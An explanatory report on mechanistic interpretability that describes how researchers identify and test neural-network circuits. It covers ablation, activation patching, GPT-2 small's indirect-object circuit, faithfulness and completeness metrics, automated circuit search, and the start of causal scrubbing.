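# Describing Neural Network Circuits with Explicit Gaps

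## What a circuit is, and where its description can have gaps

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from an automatic training procedure. Its engineers can therefore look up every weight and still not know which ones let the network finish a sentence correctly. Researchers pick one behaviour, look for the internal parts that produce it, and describe what each part does. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit.

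Descriptions of circuits are almost always incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis. For example, an experiment can show that one layer retrieves facts about Paris without showing whether other parts of the network do so too. Here, a *gap* is any part of the computation behind a behaviour that a circuit description omits, leaves unexplained or explains only roughly. Where gaps can arise depends on the parts researchers work with, which in most current work are the parts of a transformer.

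### Inside a transformer

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

The computation starts from a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in terms that later circuit research took over. At each position in the text the model keeps one running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum:

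h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two kinds of layer explained below. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part added to the logit of a particular word. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which for any one input mostly rescales all the contributions by the same factor.

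Researchers say that a part "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by its own input weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output. Many neurons share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions 100 to 1.

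*Attention heads* move information from one position to another. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in many circuit studies, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head has two parts. The first determines which positions the head reads from. It computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position, and the weights add up to one. The second part determines what the head copies. It uses another pair of matrices to transform the vector at each source position, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. For example, a head at the word "Peace" that puts a weight of 0.9 on "Nobel" adds mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "Nobel".

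To show that what an attention head copies can be studied separately from where it looks, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, saving all the attention weights from the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In a model with only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, which makes the copying easy to study by itself. A description can therefore account fully for what a head copies while leaving open why it looks where it does.

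An *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer* works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest such function sets negative numbers to zero. Each number between the two multiplications is the activation of one neuron. Because of the nonlinear function, the combined effect of two inputs may not equal the sum of their separate effects, which makes these layers harder to analyze. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them, and they called this omission a major weakness.

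### Circuits and features

A transformer can be drawn as a graph with a node for every head and every MLP layer, and an arrow wherever one node's output can enter another's input. All the arrows run forwards, from the tokens to the logits. Because the nodes share one residual stream, each head has an arrow to every head in every later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 arrows between heads alone.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of this graph, a selection of nodes and arrows that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for GPT-2 small's ability to name the recipient of a drink in a sentence about two people. A circuit is always specific to a behaviour and a set of prompts. Some circuits cover a whole task, defined by a dataset of examples, and others cover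 the model's answer to one prompt.

The nodes in these examples are *components*: attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. In an older usage, the nodes are features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. It defined a *feature* as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength. For example, it might be the "city" direction multiplied by one strength plus the "Italian" direction multiplied by another.

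Single neurons are often poor units for describing a circuit because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The probable cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

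Features are an improvement on neurons, but finding one for a concept does not settle how the model represents that concept. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has identified.

### Ablation and activation patching

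Researchers learn which parts of a network a behaviour depends on by intervening on those parts and comparing the result with the *intact model*, the original network running without intervention. In an *ablation*, they replace a component's output with a stand-in value, and the choice of value matters.

*Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, which is not a neutral value. Suppose a head adds about 5 along some direction whatever the text, and later layers depend on that constant. Setting it to zero disrupts those layers, so the head looks important even though it carries no information about the input. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of effect when zero ablation gave them noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and includes, as a check, a second run that uses averages instead.

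*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Resampling ablation* replaces it with the component's output on one other input. Both keep the network closer to its normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If every reference sentence is in English, an ablated component still carries the signal for English.

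The two methods can also give different results. Mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different insertions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws this distinction. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. On an input where the component gives 2, the neuron gives 1. Mean ablation inserts 1, so the neuron falls to 0. Resampling inserts 0 or 2 with equal chance, so the neuron averages 0.5. The damage is therefore twice as large under mean ablation as under resampling.

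*Activation patching* uses replacement in a more targeted way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Let the measure be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that it is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −3 on the Louvre prompt. A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and saves the output of one MLP layer. She then runs the Louvre prompt, pastes the saved output over the layer's own, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The measure comes out at +2.6. The model now prefers "Rome", and the patch has recovered

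(2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8

or 80 per cent of the distance between the two runs. If patching some attention head instead gives −2.3, that head recovers 10 per cent. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the experiment cannot detect parts that handle English or locations in general. It traces only what differs between the prompts.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, pasting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run to see what breaks the answer. Restoring an answer tests whether a part is sufficient, and breaking it tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. In their invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". In a run on random words, pasting in the neuron's saved output restores the answer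 because that output already includes the result of the earlier steps. Pasting in only the head's output does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restored answers would report the neuron and miss the head. A researcher who only broke answers could also miss parts, because when either of two parts is enough, breaking one changes nothing and both look unnecessary.

### Three claims and five gaps

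A successful patch supports a claim about *which parts matter*. Most circuit descriptions also include a claim about each part's *role*, for instance that a head copies the previous word. A few also include a claim about the part's *computation*, meaning how its weights turn its input into its output.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Ablation and patching give evidence about whether a part matters. A claim about a part's role implies how the part will behave on new inputs, so it needs tests on such inputs. Olah and colleagues set a high standard for evidence about computation in their work on neurons that detect curves in images. They worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, then set all the weights of a new copy by hand to follow that procedure. The copy largely mimicked the original.

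Other authors divide the work similarly. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates the questions of whether a network uses some information, what role that information plays, and how the roles fit together. This work has an older background in the philosophy of science, where, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recounts, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Philosophers of science call an account of a mechanism with blanks left in it a mechanism sketch.

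Five kinds of gap follow from the three claims. A description can omit a part that matters. It can include a part without assigning it a role, or state the part's role but not the computation it performs. Its units may be unable to express some of the information that passes between parts. The label for a part's role may be too coarse to predict what the part does. This ordering is specific to this report and is not an established taxonomy.

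An invented circuit shows all five. A small model completes "Ana lives in Rome. Ben lives in Cairo. The country where Ben lives is" with "Egypt", and researchers describe the process in three steps:

1. An early head, the tagging head, copies each resident's name to the position of that resident's city.
2. A later head, the fetching head, working at the final word "is", looks for the city that carries the right name and copies the city to the final position.
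3. A late MLP layer turns the city into its country and raises the logit of "Egypt".

A description can also omit a part of the circuit. The fetching head works at the word "is", but the name it has to match, "Ben", is two words earlier. Another head must bring the name forward, and the description doesn't mention one. Ablating everything outside the three listed parts can expose the omission, because it can leave the fetching head with no name to match. But if all the reference inputs ask about Ben, the missing head's average output still contains "Ben", and the three-part circuit passes under mean ablation. Omissions are normal in descriptions of real circuits too. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

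**A part with no known role.** Suppose the search for the circuit also found a fourth component, a head in the second layer. Ablating it lowers the lead of "Egypt" over "Italy" from 4 to 3, so it stays in the graph. Its attention falls mostly on full stops, but nobody knows what that contributes. Some search methods leave the role of every node unknown until somebody does further work. According to *S^3martCirc* (2026), most methods that find circuits by numerical optimisation model only which components matter, not how they contribute.

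**A role with no known computation.** The researchers patch the vector for Rome into the MLP layer in place of the one for Cairo, and the answer changes from "Egypt" to "Italy", as expected from the stated role. The layer might do this by storing each city separately, with a few neurons for Cairo and a few others for Rome. Or earlier layers might already have put the country into the city's vector, so that the MLP layer only reads it out. The role is the same in both cases, but removing a few neurons would tend to wipe out the answers for single cities in the first case and damage all the answers in the second. Often only part of the computation is unknown. Even for their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

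**A remainder outside the chosen units.** The researchers now want to describe the fetching head's output by its features. Suppose the output is the vector (3, 1, 0.5), and their method has learned two features, "African city" along the first coordinate and "capital" along the second. The features reproduce (3, 1, 0) and leave a remainder of (0, 0, 0.5). The remainder's squared length is 0.25, about 2.4 per cent of the output's 10.25. Even a remainder this small can matter, because Tunis is also an African capital and the third coordinate may be the only thing that distinguishes it from Cairo. Relabelling the two features cannot recover the missing information, because neither contains it. Attribution graphs, which chart how features contribute to a single output, represent such a remainder as a separate node, called the error node.

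**A label can be too coarse.** The tagging head's label is "attaches each resident's name to their city". In every prompt the researchers used, the resident was also the last person named before the city. They then try "Ana, who is married to Ben, lives in Rome." If the label were right, the head would attach "Ana" to Rome, but it attaches "Ben" because it copies the nearest preceding name. This gap is perhaps the easiest of the five to overlook, since a wrong label, unlike an unopened box, leaves no visible blank in the description.

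A circuit can reproduce the intact model's answers even if all its labels are wrong. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit of whole components, the real tagging head and the real MLP layer still run, however they are labeled. A good result in such a test is evidence that the circuit omits little that matters on the tested prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about roles, computations or labels.

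## Ablation experiments on circuits of heads and layers

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a good example of what ablation can establish about a real model. Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand in 2022, and other researchers have since retested it with different ablations, different prompts and automated search, so its gaps are unusually well documented.

### Finding the 26 heads

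The model has to finish a sentence that stops just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, choosing names, places and objects at random. For each sentence they computed the *margin*, which is the logit of the recipient ("Mary") minus the logit of the giver ("John"). A positive margin means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has an average margin of 3.56, and the margin is positive 99.3 per cent of the time.

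A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find the heads that do something like this, the researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. Their main tool was *path patching*, a kind of activation patching that measures how a head h directly affects a later part r:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
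2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its saved value, except that h takes its value from the three-name sentence. Recompute the MLP layers, and record the input that r would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give r the recorded input, and let everything after r compute as usual. The change in the margin measures the importance of the path from h to r.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, which excludes any influence that h has on r through a third head. Influence through MLP layers still counts because step 2 recomputes them. Path patching therefore treats the MLP layers as part of the connections between heads.

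With the logits as r, the method identified five heads in the last three layers. Three raise the margin. They attend mostly to the recipient's name, with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's copying matrices. The name then appeared among the five highest logits in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*. The other two heads lower the logit of the names they attend to.

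The next step back was to ask why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into their queries turned up four more heads, the *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John"). When the researchers patched these, the name movers' attention shifted towards "John". Another step back led to the heads that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has seven groups:

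| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, read the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
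| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the last word, lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the recipient's name when the name movers are missing |

For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues went further and measured what the heads pass on. They patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, some with different names and some with the two names in swapped positions. The resulting margins fit a simple formula with an average error of 7 per cent of the original margin:

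margin ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position of the repeated name matches the original sentence and −1 if it is swapped. T is 1 if the identity of the repeated name matches, 0 if it is an unrelated name, and −1 if it is the recipient's. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the margin for "John" was almost as large as the original margin for "Mary". The heads therefore send two signals, and the one about position matters more. It is less clear how the network encodes position, but lengthening the start of the sentence left the margin unchanged, which suggests that the signal carries the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than their absolute positions.

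### The unopened MLP layers

All 26 nodes in the circuit are attention heads. When the researchers ran the circuit by itself, they ablated the output of every other head but left all 12 MLP layers running. They therefore tested the 26 heads together with 12 MLP layers whose internals they had not explained.

Ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the margin. Ablating any one of the other eleven does little, but ablating all eleven together reduces the margin from 3.56 to −1.1. The later layers must therefore do something the task needs. They might transform the names in a way the name movers rely on, or they might only keep the residual stream within the range that later heads can use. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

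They also say they don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what layer normalisation contributes. Earlier research had described induction heads as copying the word that followed a previous occurrence of the current word, but here their output acts as a pointer to a position, and the researchers did not investigate how. In these cases the description gives a part's role in the circuit but not how the part computes its output.

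### What an ablation shows about the part it removes

The researchers discovered the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had found every name mover, they ablated all three at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the margin fell by only 5 per cent. Path patching in the ablated model then showed other late heads raising the recipient's logit. One of the negative name movers, which had lowered that logit before the ablation, now raised it too.

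Of the eight heads that the researchers labelled as backups, four behave much like name movers in the intact model, two copy both names equally, one favours the subject, and one attends to the subject's second mention and lowers its logit. The researchers chose the cut-off for the group arbitrarily. They guessed, but did not test, that backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

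Backups make ablation scores hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover adds 3 to the margin and a backup adds 0.2. When a researcher ablates the name mover, the backup's contribution rises to 2.8. The margin falls only from 3.2 to 2.8, so the name mover appears to contribute 0.4 although it was contributing 3. If she ablates the backup instead, the margin falls by 0.2, and she may well leave the backup out of the circuit. She has to ablate both to see that together they contribute 3.2.

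A small drop after an ablation therefore shows that the rest of the network can mostly produce the behaviour without the part, but the intact model may still use it. A large drop is stronger evidence, because it shows that the behaviour on the tested prompts depends on something the stand-in value removed or disturbed. Neither result shows what role the part plays. Finding that out requires interventions that change one piece of information at a time, as with the two signals above, or causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent.

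### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit in three ways. To test *faithfulness*, they ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers and compared the circuit's margin with the full model's. They replaced the ablated activations with averages over the three-name sentences, because averages over the ordinary sentences would still have contained information about the repeated name. The two margins differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

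That figure is less impressive next to a cruder circuit with only 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its margin differed from the model's by 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it is the better circuit, even though it has more known omissions.

*Circuit completeness* is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model has two identical pathways and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains one of them is perfectly faithful. If a researcher now removes that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other pathway. Writing m for the average margin, M for the model and C for the circuit, the test requires

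|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit. With 26 nodes there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers sampled them. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, whereas the 13-head circuit did badly. Then they searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, each time choosing the head that did the most damage. This search found sets on which circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original margin. Both circuits failed about equally. The worst sets mix heads from several groups, so they prove that something is missing without indicating what.

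The third test, *minimality*, is whether each node contributes to the circuit's effect on the margin. A node passes if, for some set K of other nodes, removing it along with K gives a noticeably different margin from removing K alone. For instance, when the other three S-inhibition heads are already removed, removing the fourth (head 10 in layer 8) lowers the margin from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed at a threshold of 1 per cent of the original margin, although two of the backup heads passed only narrowly.

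Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect. This supports the claimed role of repetition, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

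### Normalised faithfulness

Later studies mostly report faithfulness on a scale that subtracts what is left when the whole circuit is ablated:

F = (circuit margin − empty margin) / (model margin − empty margin)

The empty margin is the margin with every component in the graph ablated. If the model's margin is 4, the empty margin is 1 and the circuit's margin is 3.4, then F = (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8. Dividing 3.4 by 4 would give 0.85, but that counts the empty margin as part of the circuit's contribution.

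F can also exceed 1. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their circuit, its margin rose to 4.07, above the intact model's 3.56. A score over 1 can therefore indicate that the circuit lacks parts that work against the right answer. On models built to contain a known circuit, faithfulness scores can rank a wrong circuit above the right one.

### Automated search and redundant paths

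Tracing heads by hand is slow, so researchers have automated much of it. Most automated methods select arrows (usually called edges) instead of whole components, and they fall into three families.

The first is greedy search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts from the full graph and tries to delete one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as a three-name sentence, and measures how far the output probabilities move from the intact model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in a language model, but it takes a lot of computation. Bayat Makou, Niu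 and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract circuits from five small models.

*Attribution patching* is faster because it estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every edge, which give how fast the margin changes with each activation. If ablation would change an activation from 2 to 0.5 and the margin changes by 0.4 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.6. The method ranks edges by these estimates and keeps the top ones. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input.

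*Edge pruning* attaches an adjustable gate to every edge and trains the gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective rewards outputs close to the intact model's and penalises open gates. After training, the method rounds each gate to open or closed.

All three tend to lose redundant paths. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why by describing circuits as combinations of three gates. A node needs all its inputs in an AND gate and any one of them in an OR gate, while in an ADDER gate each input contributes a share.

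Suppose an OR gate outputs A₁ + A₂, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Greedy search first deletes A₁ and leaves it out because the output is still 1. Deleting A₂ as well lowers the output to 0, so the search keeps A₂, and the resulting circuit has only one of the two paths. Plain attribution patching drops both paths. The sum is 2, so a slight change to either input leaves the output at the cap, and both gradients are zero. In this example, averaging the gradients between the corrupted and original inputs would give both paths nonzero scores. Edge pruning keeps one path because keeping the second would increase the sparsity penalty without changing the output.

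Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains exactly one edge from each OR gate. Because these methods search for small, faithful circuits, they drop paths and return incomplete circuits even when they work as intended.

Their remedy is to search in both directions. The methods above break the answer by inserting corrupted values (*noising*). The reverse, *denoising*, restores original values in a run on the corrupted prompt. As in activation patching, noising can miss inputs to OR gates, and denoising can miss inputs to AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore assign edges that only noising finds to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds to OR gates, and edges that both find to ADDER gates. Unless the two searches are about equally strict, this comparison puts some ADDER edges in the wrong class. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined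 backup paths for the same function, much like the name movers and their backups.

Testing every combination of components would in principle expose all the redundancy, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Many exact versions of circuit search, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are also intractable, meaning that no known algorithm remains practical as networks grow. Even an exact search might not identify a single circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers enumerated every candidate circuit in tiny networks and found many with zero error.

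### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

Faithfulness is usually an average over prompts, and averages can hide errors. For example, a model might have margins of 5, 4, 4 and −1 on four prompts, getting the last one wrong, while a circuit has margins of 4, 4, 3 and 1. Both average 3, so with an empty margin of 0 the circuit scores a perfect F of 1. But the circuit gets the last prompt right, so it cannot explain the model's mistake.

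Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found this pattern in the indirect-object circuit. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. They ran several circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. These are the results under mean ablation:

| Circuit | Size | F | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
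|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit agrees with the model on 15.2 per cent of the model's errors and corrects the other 84.8 per cent. Choosing between the two names at random would give 50 per cent agreement. All three automated searches were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so their objective does not explain any such disagreement in their circuits.

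The manual circuit reproduces far fewer of the model's errors than of its correct answers, and small margins explain little of this gap. When the model only slightly prefers the wrong name, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the answer. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had given by a similar margin, to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. On the matched prompts, the manual circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors. Small margins explain more of the gap for EAP-IG, which matching narrowed from 57.4 to 39.5 percentage points.

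On other tasks the deficit shrank or vanished. When a four-layer transformer without MLP layers predicted the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers under mean ablation, and 66.3 per cent of each under resampling. On multiple-choice science questions, matching correct answers to errors by margin removed several of the gaps. On the harder question set, for instance, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0 per cent of all correct answers, 46.7 per cent of the matched correct answers and 54.9 per cent of the errors. With Gemma-2 2B on the easier set, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes.

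A circuit's gap can shrink because the circuit performs worse. When Zhang and colleagues switched the manual circuit for the Python task from mean ablation to resampling, the gap fell from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mostly because the circuit stopped reproducing correct answers. The choice of ablation also matters for the indirect-object circuit. Under resampling, it reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors, but its F dropped to 0.644.

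Including more errors in the search data helped only partly. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

They had more success restoring parts that the manual circuit had left out. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a particular head at a particular position, and kept 63. On 26,000 fresh prompts with 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to between 17 and 41 per cent. Shifting the circuit's output towards the giver's name raised it to 20 per cent and reduced agreement on correct answers by the same amount as the 63 additions. So the gain depends on which nodes they restored. On another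 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

The researchers then traced how the restored nodes cause mistakes. For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model answers "Courtney". Information about the object ("bone") reaches the S-inhibition heads and changes the signal they send to the name movers. Patching just this changed signal into the original circuit produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Replacing the object information with that of "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of them. The researchers could not determine which property of the object matters. A second route starts with five heads in the first layer, which alter how the recipient's name is represented in the name movers' keys. Making this change to the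 keys reproduced 35 of the errors. This route passes through MLP layers that nobody has analyzed.

The 63 added nodes outnumber the 26 original ones by more than two to one. Ablating the added nodes had barely hurt performance on the prompts the model gets right, which make up over 99 per cent of the total. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's successes on this task fairly well but its failures poorly. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing the model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, since a circuit could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

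### Whether the circuit depends on the prompts

Most circuit studies choose a dataset, search once, and call the result the circuit for the task. This assumes that the model handles every prompt in the dataset the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this assumption can fail unnoticed. They mixed two tasks in equal parts: sums such as "10 + 50 =", and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuits for the two tasks differ. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score (F) of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Yet a single search on the mixed dataset returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition, matching the dedicated circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.60. Of its edges, 15 per cent were shared only with the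 addition circuit, 55 per cent only with the box circuit, and 28 per cent with both. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same blending within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people in the sentence instead of two, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. Those seven, which include pairs from the indirect-object task in all three models, are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other.

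Other evidence suggests that the same heads can function differently on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching. On the indirect-object task, the circuits cluster by sentence structure, and the same heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. The model also reuses components across languages, though the signals between them are often specific to one language. A circuit drawn only as a set of heads would not show these differences.

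Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating circuits with different edges as different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (a family of openly available language models) for a task that only requires copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. They grouped the words into bands by how common they were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches on words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. To check their method, the researchers trained small transformers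 to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected two mechanisms.

The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only word frequency, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the form of the problem. Both studies also give reasons to distrust low edge overlap as a sign of different mechanisms, and to test each circuit on the other's prompts instead. Such tests must keep only the edges the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

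Researchers have proposed two ways to handle the dependence on prompts. Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges appear to matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. In all seven cases of complete transfer failure, this grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. But only four of the seven cases then produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, and for the other pairs the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

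Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, include uncertainty in the circuit description. They run a search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and count how often it selects each component or edge. A part that nearly always appears is "in", one that nearly never appears is "out", and the method abstains on the rest. If each run deletes examples with probability p and a decision requires a share of votes above τ, then with high confidence the decision stays the same under any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the ratio is 4.85, so the guarantee covers four changes. The abstentions mark parts for which there is too little evidence to decide whether they belong, but they can miss gaps, because if the search drops the same backup path on every run, the method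 certifies that path as "out".

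## Tests that swap activations a hypothesis treats as equivalent

An ablation test leaves the parts inside a circuit running as usual, so its result doesn't depend on the role researchers assign to each part. Testing a role requires an experiment whose outcome does depend on it. Suppose researchers think a head signals only whether a number is greater than 3. The head's output for 8 should then work as well as its output for 5, so they can swap one for the other mid-run. If the network's answers get worse, the stated role leaves something out.

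### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a nonprofit that studies AI safety, turns this idea into an algorithm. Researchers supply three things:

- The network's computation, drawn as a graph. They may merge or split nodes as they like, as long as the graph gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset.
- A *hypothesis graph*, a stated account of which internal values matter, what each depends on and how they combine.
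- A mapping that pairs each node of the hypothesis graph with a node of the network's graph. Every arrow in the hypothesis graph must have a counterpart in the network.

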